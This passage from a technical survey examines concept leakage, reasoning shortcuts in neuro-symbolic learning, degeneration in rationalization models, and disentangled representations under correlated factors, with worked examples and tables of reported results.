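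The results on the birds support the claim about interventions. With the added term, the model with 500 unnamed channels predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939) and improved when someone corrected its concepts. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different starting values and 2.0 without the added term. However, comparing the five largest weights reveals little about what hundreds of smaller ones contribute together. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected, so some of its accuracy probably came from information that nobody had named.

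The defence doesn't extend to shortcuts. Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage as an instance of shortcut learning, but leaked information can also be a core feature, such as the missing sign. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but argues that they apply to neural networks in general. That is a fair reply to people who blame concept models in particular, but it offers no reassurance to someone who chose a concept model to avoid shortcuts.

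In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the core feature c is the only named concept, and the spuriously correlated feature s can pass through an unnamed channel. Even when the model receives the true value of c, adding s cuts the loss by about two thirds, so the proposed loss term encourages the model to use s. The model then learns the same predictor as before, which fails when s is reversed. Correcting c would change the predictor's confidence but never its answer.

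This leakage would not be benign by the paper's definition, because localisation fails. On its own, c reduces the loss by 0.193, but once the model has s, it reduces the loss by only 0.039. The recommended training doesn't enforce localisation, though, and nobody can tell from the training data that s is the feature to exclude.

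## Can two parts reach the right answer through the wrong signal?

A concept bottleneck model needs people to label its concepts, which is expensive. If people already know how the concepts determine the final label, they can write this as fixed rules and train the first module on the final labels alone. Researchers call such a system neuro-symbolic. In a standard example, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the only label is their sum. A perception network has to learn to recognise the digits, and a rule adds them.

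Unlike a learned label predictor, fixed rules can't learn to exploit extra detail in the concepts. But the perception network still learns only from the error in the final answer, so it can give the concepts the wrong meanings as long as the answers come out right.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs, but the given rules still produce the correct label for every training example. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will still make the car stop at the right times. But if engineers reuse that network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

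Longer training or more examples of the same kind won't correct this, because the training error is already as low as it can be. The problem can also occur without a spurious correlation in the data. The car's network could confuse pedestrians with red lights even if the two appeared independently, because the rule treats them alike.

### Sixteen solutions to a two-bit task

A small task shows how much difference it makes to read each object separately. Suppose each example contains two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training data include all four combinations of digits.

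The first case is a network that takes both pictures together and outputs two bits. The inputs 00 and 11 both have the label 0, so the network can output either 00 or 11 for each of them, which gives four possibilities. The inputs 01 and 10 allow another four. So 4 × 4 = 16 concept assignments give every correct label, but only one of them matches the pictures. In one of the wrong assignments, the network always outputs 0 for the first picture and puts the XOR answer in the second bit. The perception network then computes XOR itself, and the rule just returns the second bit.

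Now suppose the network processes each picture separately, so its prediction for one digit can't depend on the other. Changing either digit changes the label, so it must also change the prediction for that digit. Each prediction must therefore either copy the digit or invert it. Inverting only one would make every label wrong, so the network must copy both or invert both. Giving the network the true value of one digit in one example rules out inverting both.

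The inverted solution always gives the right answer for XOR, but not for other tasks. If someone reuses the two bits to compute AND, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, the answer will be right for two of the four combinations.

The same reasoning gives the number of perfect solutions, including the true one, when training includes something extra:

| Training signal | Bits read together | Bits read separately |
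|---|---|---|
| XOR labels only | 16 | 2 |
| XOR labels and the true value of one bit in one example | 8 | 1 |
| XOR labels and reconstruction of the digits from the concepts | 4 | 2 |
| XOR labels and AND labels | 4 | 1 |

Reading the pictures separately removes 14 of the 15 wrong solutions. It also makes each concept label more useful, because what the network learns about a digit in one example applies wherever that digit appears. A network that reads the pictures together can treat each combination as a new case. The XOR labels can't rule out the remaining wrong solution, however the network is built.

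These counts assume that all four combinations occur. If the two digits always match in training, the label is always 0, and the network only has to read both pictures the same way. Separate reading then allows four solutions, including one that reads every picture as 0.

### The general count

Marconato and colleagues extend this kind of count to any set of rules. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network reports for it, and β(g) the label that follows from the rules. The number of perfect solutions is the number of functions α available to the network that satisfy

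β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support

where the support is the set of combinations that occur in the data at all. The theorem assumes that the input fully determines the true concepts and that each combination of concepts has exactly one correct label. It counts only solutions that give a definite report for each combination. If there are at least two of these, some systems can also use any of the infinitely many probabilistic mixtures of them.

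If a network reads everything together and every combination occurs, it can report each of the n combinations that share a label as any of those n. This gives nⁿ possibilities for that label, and multiplying these numbers over all the labels gives the total. With three bits instead of two, four combinations share each label, so the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

The formula suggests four ways to reduce the number of wrong solutions:

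- Add rules, or train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Only assignments that work for every task remain.
- Widen the support or label some of the concepts. In the simple case above, fully labelling v of the n combinations that share a label reduces nⁿ to nⁿ⁻ᵛ.
- Require the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts. Different combinations must then have different reports, so nⁿ falls to n!, the number of ways to order n things.
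- Restrict the network, for example by making its report on each object depend only on that object.

A designer can apply the last restriction by using one network for all objects or a separate one for each. With three bits, separate networks allow the true solution and three others, because any two networks can invert their bits without changing the label. A single shared network allows only the true solution, because inverting all three bits would change the label. Sharing parameters therefore works better than separating them in this task, and Marconato and colleagues recommend it for objects of the same kind, such as digits.

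### Experiments on digits and driving

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of every concept combination that implies it. The semantic loss penalises a network for concepts that conflict with the rules, while a separate neural layer predicts the label. Logic tensor networks also use a penalty, but measure how well the concepts satisfy the rules on a scale from false to true.

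The researchers first used data that included every combination of concepts. For each system, they trained networks until they had 30 that predicted the labels almost perfectly. When the networks processed all the objects together, every XOR model learned a reasoning shortcut, as did between 83% and 100% of the models that added digits. None of the models learned a shortcut when a single network processed each object separately.

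They then removed some combinations, so the training data in MNIST-EvenOdd contain only 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs of digits, and no pair mixes an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs give four equations for five unknown reports, such as "the reports for 0 and 6 must add up to 6". The odd pairs also give four equations for five unknowns. Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 perfect solutions even when the network reads each digit separately, but solving the equations for whole digits from 0 to 9 gives 6 × 6 = 36.

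In the runs the researchers examined, DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network both learned shortcuts that labelled every image as one of only three digits. One such shortcut reads every 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, every 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and every 4 and 9 as 7. It gets all the training sums right even though it misreads every digit.

The table gives each system's F1 score for recognising the digits, from 0 to 100, when the researchers added various aids for reading the digits separately. F1 combines precision and recall. The entropy term encourages a network to use all ten digits about equally often.

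| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any aid, the scores for predicting the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, so good answers gave no hint of the poor concepts.

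In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough, because each settles one of the two sets of equations. In practice, those labels alone barely helped. The count covers only perfect solutions, but training can get stuck at an imperfect one, and DeepProbLog failed to recognise even the two labelled digits. For the logic tensor network, the researchers had given the labels very little weight because the labels interfered with the rest of training.

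The equations may also explain why the combination worked for two of the systems. Only two of the 36 solutions use all ten digits. One is the true solution, and the other reads every even digit as an odd one and vice versa. The entropy term favours these two, and a label for 4 or 9 then rules out the false one. The combination helped the semantic loss less, probably because its extra layer can adapt to wrong concepts.

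Training on two tasks was more reliable. A network trained only to add the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3 could label the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get each sum right. All three systems had concept scores of 0.0 when trained on addition alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 when trained on multiplication alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when trained on both. But someone has to find several tasks that depend on the same concepts and constrain them in different ways.

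The last experiment used BDD-OIA, which contains frames from driving videos, with 21 concepts, such as "green light" and "obstacle on the left", and four possible actions. In this dataset, 280 combinations of concepts lead to "stop", so that action alone allows 280²⁸⁰ assignments if a network reads all the concepts together. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Part of the remaining error comes from the labels, because for left turns the annotators had often marked a concept as absent when the correct action required it.

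### Which rules leave only one solution?

It would help to know before training whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the rules as constraints on which concept name each network output receives. An output keeps the same name wherever it occurs, so the analysis suits networks that already process each object separately and in the same way.

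In one example, the concepts are the digits 0 to 3, and the training data pair 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, so both pairs sum to 3. Eight ways of assigning a different digit to each output satisfy the constraints. Learning the correct digit for the first output leaves two of these assignments, and learning it for the second leaves one.

In general, if there are k shortcuts and r concept names, identifying the true assignment takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. It never takes more labels than there are outputs on which the valid assignments disagree. Here the minimum is two labels and the maximum is four, and two are enough if the questions are chosen well.

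Takemura and colleagues also give a test that every shortcut-free set of rules must pass: swapping two concept names in a valid assignment never produces another valid one. But rules can pass this test and still allow a shortcut. Suppose there are three outputs, and the rules require each to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The valid assignments are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two names never turns one of these into another, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does.

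A complete check therefore has to search for alternative assignments, which Takemura and colleagues do with a logic solver. If the solver finds a shortcut, their repair procedure fixes one of the concepts assigned incorrectly in the shortcut and searches again, until only the intended assignment is left. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large set of rules. Finding the smallest repair is also hard in general.

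Most of the analysis considers only assignments that give each output a different name. This restriction is reasonable if the network or its training enforces it. In MNIST-EvenOdd, however, it reduces 36 solutions to two and excludes the three-digit shortcuts that the networks learned. The solver can also search without the restriction, which would be safer for a network that can give different outputs the same name.

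### One labelled picture per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to make a few concept labels influence the whole of training. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, z. For each concept c, the average of the encodings of its labelled pictures is a prototype, m_c. The network then assigns concepts according to distance:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

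where x is the picture and the sum includes every concept c′ that could apply in place of c. Training uses both the labelled pictures and the rules. In an ordinary network, an unlabelled picture affects training only through the rules, so any report that corrects the sum will do. With prototypes, the update also depends on how close the picture's encoding is to each prototype. A handwritten 8 that resembles the labelled 8 is therefore less likely to become a 5 merely because that would make a sum come out right.

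With one labelled example for each concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, another synthetic task. The method can also work when some concepts have no labelled example, if at least two concepts in each set of alternatives have one. The missing prototypes then start at random positions around the average of the known ones.

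Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that the method reduces the number of possible shortcuts. Like Marconato and colleagues, they assume that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. They further assume that all pictures of the same concept have encodings closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one. In other words, they assume that the network already sorts the pictures into the right groups and can only be wrong about which concept each group represents.

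The assumption that an encoder will group images by the right feature is plausible for handwritten digits, which differ mainly in shape. It is less plausible for photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which the encoder could easily group by the ground. One labelled photograph of a cow on grass would then give the name "cow" to the group of animals on grass. The measured improvements don't depend on this assumption, but they may not carry over to data where a spurious feature is the easiest one to sort by.

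### When the second part learns too

Fixed rules limit what the perception network can output, but if the second module also learns, it can adapt to a wrong output. In the two-bit task with separate reading, the number of perfect solutions rises from two to four, because the second module can correct for one inverted bit by inverting its answer. If the network reads both bits together, the number rises from 16 to 84.

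Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, study a text classifier with two learned modules. A generator reads a whole review and selects a small part of it, and a predictor classifies the review from the selected words alone. The modules train jointly, with extra loss terms that keep the selection short and the selected words close together. The selected words are meant to explain the prediction, and a common argument for the design is that a word the generator leaves out can't have contributed to it.

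The predictor reads only the words the generator selects, but the generator reads the whole review, so its selection can signal the label. Imagine 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, that all contain both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of either mark doesn't help predict the label. The generator selects the full stop from 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, and the comma from the rest. Of the 500 selected full stops, 450 come from positive reviews, so a predictor that answers "positive" when it receives a full stop is right 90% of the time.

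Let Y be the label, Z the selected text and g the generator. In the original data, a full stop doesn't change the probability of either label, so P(Y | Z) = P(Y) when Z is a full stop. But the predictor learns from text the generator has selected, where the label's probability is P(Y | Z, g), which can be quite different. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this distinction. They show a beer review, which they admit is cherry-picked, where the generator selected only a full stop and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

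The two modules can reach such an arrangement without anyone intending it. Suppose an untrained generator happens to select full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence of a positive review. Selecting full stops from positive reviews then reduces the error, so the generator does it more often, and full stops become stronger evidence of a positive review. Researchers had observed this before and called it degeneration.

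The split has therefore added a correlation that the data lacked. This correlation may continue to hold on new reviews as long as the two modules stay together, because the generator detects the sentiment and encodes it in its selection. The harm arises when someone relies on the selected words. A full stop doesn't explain the prediction to a reader. People also use selections as a cleaned dataset for training other models, and those models would learn to associate full stops with positive sentiment. This leakage can also hide an ordinary shortcut, because a full stop doesn't show which words the generator used to reach its decision.

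### How much of the effect is memorisation?

Liu and colleagues offer an experiment on reviews of beer aroma as evidence for the added correlation. They removed the prediction error from the generator's training, so it selected about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. To check whether the fragments contained real evidence of sentiment, the researchers tested the full-text predictor on them. Its accuracy was only about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns.

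However, that predictor did not perform well on the validation reviews, which it had not seen in training. The generator selects words from new reviews in the same way as from old ones, so if its selections really were correlated with the label, the correlation should carry over to new reviews from the same source. Memorisation better explains a correlation that exists only in the training reviews. There were about 30,000 of these reviews, and a fragment of about 14 words could be distinctive enough for a network to remember its label. Liu and colleagues also attribute the poor validation result to overfitting, which they say simple patterns encourage.

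The generator's training also didn't reward correct predictions, so the feedback loop behind collusion was missing and nothing pushed the generator to encode the label. The experiment shows that high training accuracy isn't evidence of a sensible selection, but it gives little support to the claim that selection creates a correlation in clean data.

The 58% figure is uncertain too. A predictor trained on whole reviews may do badly on scattered words simply because they differ from its training data. The fragments may therefore contain more real evidence than the 58% suggests, in which case less of the 95% came from meaningless patterns.

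### An attacker that looks for meaningless patterns

Liu and colleagues propose adding a third module, the attacker, which also selects words from each review but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong label. This is easy if the predictor treats a full stop as positive, since the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, but harder if the predictor relies on real praise, which most negative reviews contain little of.

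Training alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker learns to fool the current predictor. In the other, the generator and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to assign every label equal probability when given the attacker's selection.

An obvious worry is that many reviews contain both praise and criticism. The attacker could select real praise from a negative review, and the predictor would then learn to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let P₁ be the proportion of positive reviews from which the generator selects some piece of praise, and P₂ the proportion of negative reviews from which the attacker selects it. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the predictor's confidence that the praise is positive settles at

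1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is never below 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right answer.

The same formula gives a confidence of 0.75 for the full stop, because a full stop is available in every review and P₁ and P₂ can both be 1. If the attacker can find a piece of praise in only a tenth as many reviews as the generator can, the confidence is about 0.95. The cross-entropy loss on a positive review is then 0.05 for the praise and 0.29 for the full stop. Without the attacker, a perfect code based on punctuation could have reduced the loss to almost zero. The remedy therefore gives the generator a reason to prefer words that are rare in reviews with the opposite label, although the generator can still use the code.

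The researchers measured the effect by comparing the words the generator selected with the words people had marked as relevant. The table gives the prediction accuracy and the F1 score for this overlap when the generator selects about 10% of each review.

| Reviews | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with attacker | Overlap, standard | Overlap, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 79.7% | 82.8% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
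| Beer: aroma | 82.9% | 86.3% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer: palate | 84.7% | 86.6% | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 97.5% | 97.0% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 96.0% | 96.5% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The standard model for hotel service was right 97.5% of the time, but the words it selected overlapped poorly with those that annotators considered relevant. Adding the attacker improved the overlap considerably and hardly changed the accuracy. A low overlap doesn't prove collusion, since a generator can find useful words that the annotators left out. But the overlap improved in every comparison in the table, and also when the generator selected 20% or 30% of the text in the beer reviews. The text experiments used a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much the smaller gains would vary between runs.

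On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the standard predictor, but only about half the time, roughly the rate of guessing, against a predictor trained with the remedy. The second result is weaker evidence than the overlap scores because that predictor had trained against the same attacker.

FR, one of the best earlier remedies, makes the two modules less separate by having the generator and the predictor share one encoder, so each constrains what the other can learn. At the 10% setting, FR had overlap scores of 50.8, 64.2 and 60.2 on the three sets of beer reviews, slightly better than the standard model. Adding the attacker to FR raised the scores to 57.7, 66.9 and 62.6.

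The attacker can exploit only patterns that also occur in reviews with the opposite label. Suppose a brewery's name appears almost entirely in positive reviews because the brewery happened to be popular when people collected the data. The attacker will seldom find the name in a negative review, so the predictor can keep using the name as it does real praise. To study only the correlations that selection adds, Liu and colleagues used a version of the beer reviews from which earlier researchers had manually removed the spurious correlations.

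## Do disentangled representations survive correlated training data?

With a disentangled representation of the cow and camel photographs, a classifier could use the coordinate for the animal and ignore the one for the ground.

Most methods for learning disentangled representations use no labels. Instead, they train the coordinates to be statistically independent. This is a doubtful goal when the factors themselves are correlated, as they usually are when there is a spurious correlation to avoid.

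### How training rewards independent coordinates

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested six of these methods, all based on the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from numbers drawn at random from those distributions. Training minimises

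reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for picture x, and p(z) is a fixed target, usually a normal distribution with independent coordinates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. One method, the β-VAE, increases the weight β. Two others, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise the total correlation,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_d))

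where q(z) is the distribution of the encodings over the whole dataset. The total correlation is zero only if all d coordinates are independent.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The penalties generally made the randomly drawn coordinates less dependent on each other. But people normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods a stronger penalty made the means more dependent. The random starting values and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels for the factors.

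### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose two factors, z₁ for the animal and z₂ for the ground, are independent and both have a standard normal distribution. A plot of many pairs is a round cloud. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

and the cloud looks exactly as it did before, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal quantities. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing the picture will produce the same pictures equally often. A method that receives only the pictures therefore can't tell whether the animal and the ground produced them or two mixtures of the animal and the ground.

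Locatello and colleagues prove that this holds for any independent factors with a probability density, not just normal ones. For two uniform factors, for example, one can stretch each until it is normal, rotate the pair and then reverse the stretching. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, but changing either factor changes both coordinates. Since the angle of rotation can vary, infinitely many mixed encodings fit the data as well as the true one.

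*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more pictures doesn't help. It adds that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, so some models may learn the true factors in practice. But this depends on built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data, and the independence penalty doesn't supply them.

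### Two factors with a correlation of 0.9

When the factors are independent, the penalty can't distinguish the true encoding from a mixed one. When they are correlated, it prefers a mixed one. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are normal and each has a variance of 1, but their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances of

(1 + 1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9 and (1 + 1 − 1.8)/2 = 0.1

and a covariance of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The mixtures are therefore independent, while the mutual information between the true factors is 1.2 bits. A penalty on dependence is zero for the mixed encoding and positive for the true one.

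In the photographs, the sum would separate typical cow pictures from typical camel pictures, and the difference would measure how unusual the combination is. If cow and grass are both +1 and camel and sand are both −1, a cow on sand and a camel on grass both have a sum of zero, so the sum alone can't distinguish them. A classifier that also uses the difference can still identify the animal, so the mixed encoding has lost no information. But neither coordinate represents only the ground, so a designer can't remove the ground by deleting one of them.

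Rescaling the two mixtures to equal variance and rotating them gives other pairs of independent coordinates, but none matches the true factors. In the closest pair, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.85 with its own factor and 0.53 with the other.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are dependent and the model's target distribution has independent coordinates, the model can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates are entangled, meaning that they mix the factors. A disentangled decoder fed with independent coordinates would combine the factors freely, so it would generate rare combinations, such as tall people with tiny feet, more often than they occur in the data. In the example, this worsens its fit by at least 1.2 bits per picture, assuming that each picture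 determines its factors.

### What became entangled

The proof shows that the training objective favours entanglement, but a network's architecture might still favour the true factors. Träuble and colleagues tested this on three sets of artificial or laboratory pictures whose factors are known: Shapes3D (a coloured object in a room), dSprites (flat white shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). They correlated one pair of factors by drawing training pictures with probability

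p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. With σ = 0.2, a combination whose factors differ by half their range is only about 4% as likely as a matching one, compared with 77% when σ = 0.7. All the other factors varied independently.

The researchers trained 180 models on each version of the data, using six methods with six settings each and five random starts per setting. This produced 2,880 models across sixteen versions, and later experiments with paired pictures brought the total to 4,260.

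The entanglement score for two factors measures how strongly a shared coordinate links them, based on how useful each coordinate is for predicting each factor. The table gives the average score for the correlated pair. Without correlation, the typical score for other pairs was 0.08 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.15 on MPI3D.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
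|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Entanglement increased with correlation on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. There, even the best-scoring model trained on the strongest correlation had one coordinate along the main line of the correlation and another at right angles to it, much like the sum and difference above. The usual disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, did not reveal the problem.

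The models could still represent unfamiliar combinations despite the entanglement. The same Shapes3D model could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, although such pictures had almost no chance of appearing in training. Their encodings extended the grid formed by the encodings of the training pictures. Entanglement does harm when someone wants to use one factor without the other. For instance, when one of the correlated factors was a sensitive attribute, predictions of the other factor depended on it more as the correlation grew.

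### Repair with a few labels or paired pictures

A few labels may be enough to separate the two factors, since the mixed coordinates still contain both. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled coordinates in a trained model and used linear regression to predict the true factors from them. With 100 labelled pictures, the Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15, so some entanglement remained. Linear regression failed in some cases, such as when a factor had no natural order, like colour, or when more than two coordinates were mixed. A small neural network could do better in those cases.

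They also trained models on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, without labeling which one. The method estimates which coordinates have changed and makes the encodings agree on the rest. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, changing only z₁ by an amount δ changes both the sum and the difference by δ/√2. Two coordinates therefore change in the mixed encoding but only one changes in the true encoding, which pushes training toward the true one.

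The pairs worked better than the labels, and disentanglement was often perfect however strong the correlation was. The pairs also preserved the correlation, because when one correlated factor changed, its new value still came from the usual range given the other factor. Video frames could provide such pairs when most of the scene stays still. But if an animal and its background always change together, as they might between two camera-trap sites, the pairs would not separate them.

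### Labels for every factor are not enough

One might expect full supervision to solve the problem, but Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show that it doesn't. They consider two factors, s₁ and s₂, with a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training and none in the test. Ordinary regression, trained on the true values of both factors, estimates s₁ as

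0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂

It uses the wrong measurement because the correlation helps compensate for the noise. Funke and colleagues compare this with adding a requirement that the two estimates be independent, and with a weaker requirement that they be conditionally independent. The table gives the share of the factors' variation that the estimates explain.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 (training) | No correlation (test) |
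|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Plus independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Plus conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring independence is worse than adding nothing, because accurate estimates of correlated factors have to be correlated. Conditional independence requires

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

where z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates. Among photographs of cows, for example, the animal coordinate must not reveal anything about the ground coordinate. The coordinates may still be correlated over the whole dataset, as long as the factors themselves account for it. The horn probabilities in the earlier concept example would fail this test, because among horned animals they were 0.95 on grass and 0.73 on sand.

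This solution loses one percentage point of accuracy in training and none in the test. Funke and colleagues also report gains on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, where the proof for linear problems no longer applies. But the method needs labels for the factors, so someone has to know that the ground matters and record it.

The labels may also be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of recognising activities from people's movements. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, which resembles running. If one person hardly ever walks briskly in the training data, the model may mistake that person's brisk walk for a run. Conditioning on the label "walking" doesn't fix this, because strolling and brisk walking are still correlated with who is moving. Forcing independence within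 the label then discards information that helps tell walking from running.

Hu and Chen therefore group the examples under each label into clusters and require independence within each cluster, alternating between improving the clusters and improving the representation. They report an average gain of 7.8% in accuracy over the best alternative on seven datasets. The method depends on good clusters, because if one cluster combines both kinds of walk, the method discards the difference between them, which makes the next round of clustering worse.

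### Possible combinations matter more than common ones

The support of a dataset is the set of combinations of factor values that occur in it. It is factorised if every value of one factor occurs with every value of the others. Independent factors have factorised support, but correlated factors can have it too. For example, animal and ground have a correlation of 0.9 in the photographs, but all four combinations occur.

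Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, reward a representation for factorised support instead of independence. For each pair of coordinates, they take the values in a batch of pictures and recombine them in every possible way. The penalty is the greatest distance from a recombined point to the nearest real one:

d = max over recombined z of (min over real z′ of distance(z, z′))

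The animal photographs show why this can favour the true encoding. If cow and grass are coded as +1, and camel and sand as −1, the four combinations are the corners of a square. Recombining their coordinates only produces the same corners, so the penalty is zero. In the sum-and-difference encoding, the points are (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). Recombining those coordinates gives points such as (√2, √2), which is 1.41 away from the nearest real point. How often each combination occurs makes no difference, as long as all four appear in the batch.

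If the batch contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the true encoding has a penalty of 2, because recombining its coordinates produces a cow on sand, which is not in the batch. The mixed encoding has a penalty of zero, so the criterion now selects the mixed encoding instead. The criterion also needs factors with a limited range. Normally distributed factors can take any value, so their support is the whole plane, which stays the same under any rotation.

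Roth and colleagues tested the criterion, which they call HFS, on data with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors, and on data where every factor was correlated with one common factor. The table gives the median disentanglement score on Shapes3D, on a scale of 0 to 100, measured on uncorrelated test pictures.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Common factor |
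|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| HFS | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

Adding HFS raised the scores in every reported setting, but they still fell steeply as more factors became correlated. On dSprites, the combined method scored 49.9 without correlation and 19.7 with a single correlated pair. On MPI3D, tuning set the weight of the independence terms to zero, which means HFS worked best alone. Like other unsupervised methods, HFS relies on the architecture to favour the true factors.

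A newer method also avoids penalising dependence. It rewards coordinates that can be recombined into valid pictures under mixing rules chosen in advance. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a disentanglement score of 0.84 on uncorrelated Shapes3D pictures and about 0.80 with one, two or three pairs of correlated factors. This drop is much smaller, but the result comes from three random starts, and the mixing rules supply information about the factors that HFS doesn't have.

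### When does an efficient code keep factors apart?

The range of factor combinations in the training data can affect disentanglement even if the training objective doesn't explicitly reward it. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study a linear code in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. Activities can't be negative, the factors must be perfectly recoverable from them, and training minimises the squared activities and weights. They call the code modular if each unit depends on only one factor.

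The constant explains the result. Suppose s₁ and s₂ each range from −1 to 1 with a mean of zero. Two separate units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, need a constant of 1 each to avoid negative values. A mixed unit, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs a constant b large enough for the lowest sum in the data. Averaging the squared activities shows that mixing uses less energy only if

b² + 2C < 2

where C is the covariance of the factors. If both factors are sometimes −1 together, b has to be 2 and separate units are cheaper. If the data lack this corner and the lowest sum is −1.2, then b is 1.2. With uncorrelated factors, 1.44 is less than 2, so mixing is cheaper. Removing a corner of the data can therefore produce a mixed code even when the factors are uncorrelated.

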